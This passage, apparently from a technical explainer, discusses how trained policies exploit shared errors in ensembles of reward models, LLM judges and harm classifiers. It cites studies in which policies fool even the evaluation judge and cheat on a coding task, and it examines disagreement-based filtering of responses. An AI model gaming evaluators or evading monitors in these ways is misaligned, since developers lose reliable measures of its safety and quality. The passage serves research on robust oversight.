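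*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models made policies less likely to exploit reward errors but did not stop them, because all the members had similar error patterns. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

Using evaluators from different companies may not be enough to stop a policy from exploiting them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, using as the reward the average score from four evaluators: the policy itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average score kept rising.

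Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading LLM judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges had the same correlation ρ, nine judges would be equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8ρ) independent ones, which is two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones.

None of these training experiments used harm classifiers, but two findings on fixed outputs suggest that harm classifiers also share errors. In the audit of jailbreak responses, when three classifiers were wrong, the fourth usually was too. Refusal sentences also fooled several guard models.

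A shared error can also affect the judge that researchers use to check the result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares policies trained against judges that do and don't reason before scoring. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies learned to exploit non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the stronger "gold" judge used for evaluation, partly because their outputs fooled it too. Without human labels, such a policy would look like a success.

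### What to do when classifiers disagree

Some methods use disagreement to decide which responses to train on. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions with two LLM judges that each rated responses on a numerical scale. If the two ratings were too far apart, the method replaced the response's reward with the average for its group, so the response had no effect on the update.

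The method can also give more weight to confident judges. It reads the probability that a judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, and sets

weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

A judge that is certain that the score is 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge that is split evenly between 1 and 5 has an average of 3 and a variance of 4, so it gets a weight of 0.2. The weighted average of the two scores is (1 × 4 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2 = 3.83.

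These are the scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations:

| Judges used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, simple average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping disputed responses | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and dropping disputed responses | 0.364 |

Averaging alone did not beat the best single judge, but dropping disputed responses did. On science questions, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

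The medical result also looks fragile. On a smaller set of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 when training kept every response, 0.273 when it dropped the most disputed 2%, and 0.330 when it dropped the most disputed 5%. It's hard to see why dropping 2% would be so much worse than dropping none or 5%, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs for other reasons. Confidence weights may also help less with harm classifiers, since guard models make many of their mistakes with high confidence.

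Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could remove responses in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. This is a serious drawback for harm training, because if a harmful story is dropped when only one of two classifiers flags it, training never discourages it. In the LeetCode experiment, discarding the responses that a monitor flagged was also less effective at preventing cheating than penalising them.

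Suppose a policy generates 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful, and two classifiers each have a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 106 responses, 16 of them harmful. Dropping all 106 removes the penalty from nearly a third of the harmful responses, while penalising all 106 also penalises about 90 harmless ones.

A developer could instead send the disputed responses to human labellers. About 15% of these are harmful, compared with 5% of all responses, so the labellers would find about three times as many harmful responses as in a random sample of the same size. But two of the 50 harmful responses get past both classifiers, or more if the classifiers share errors. The labellers would see these only if the developer also sampled responses that both classifiers pass.
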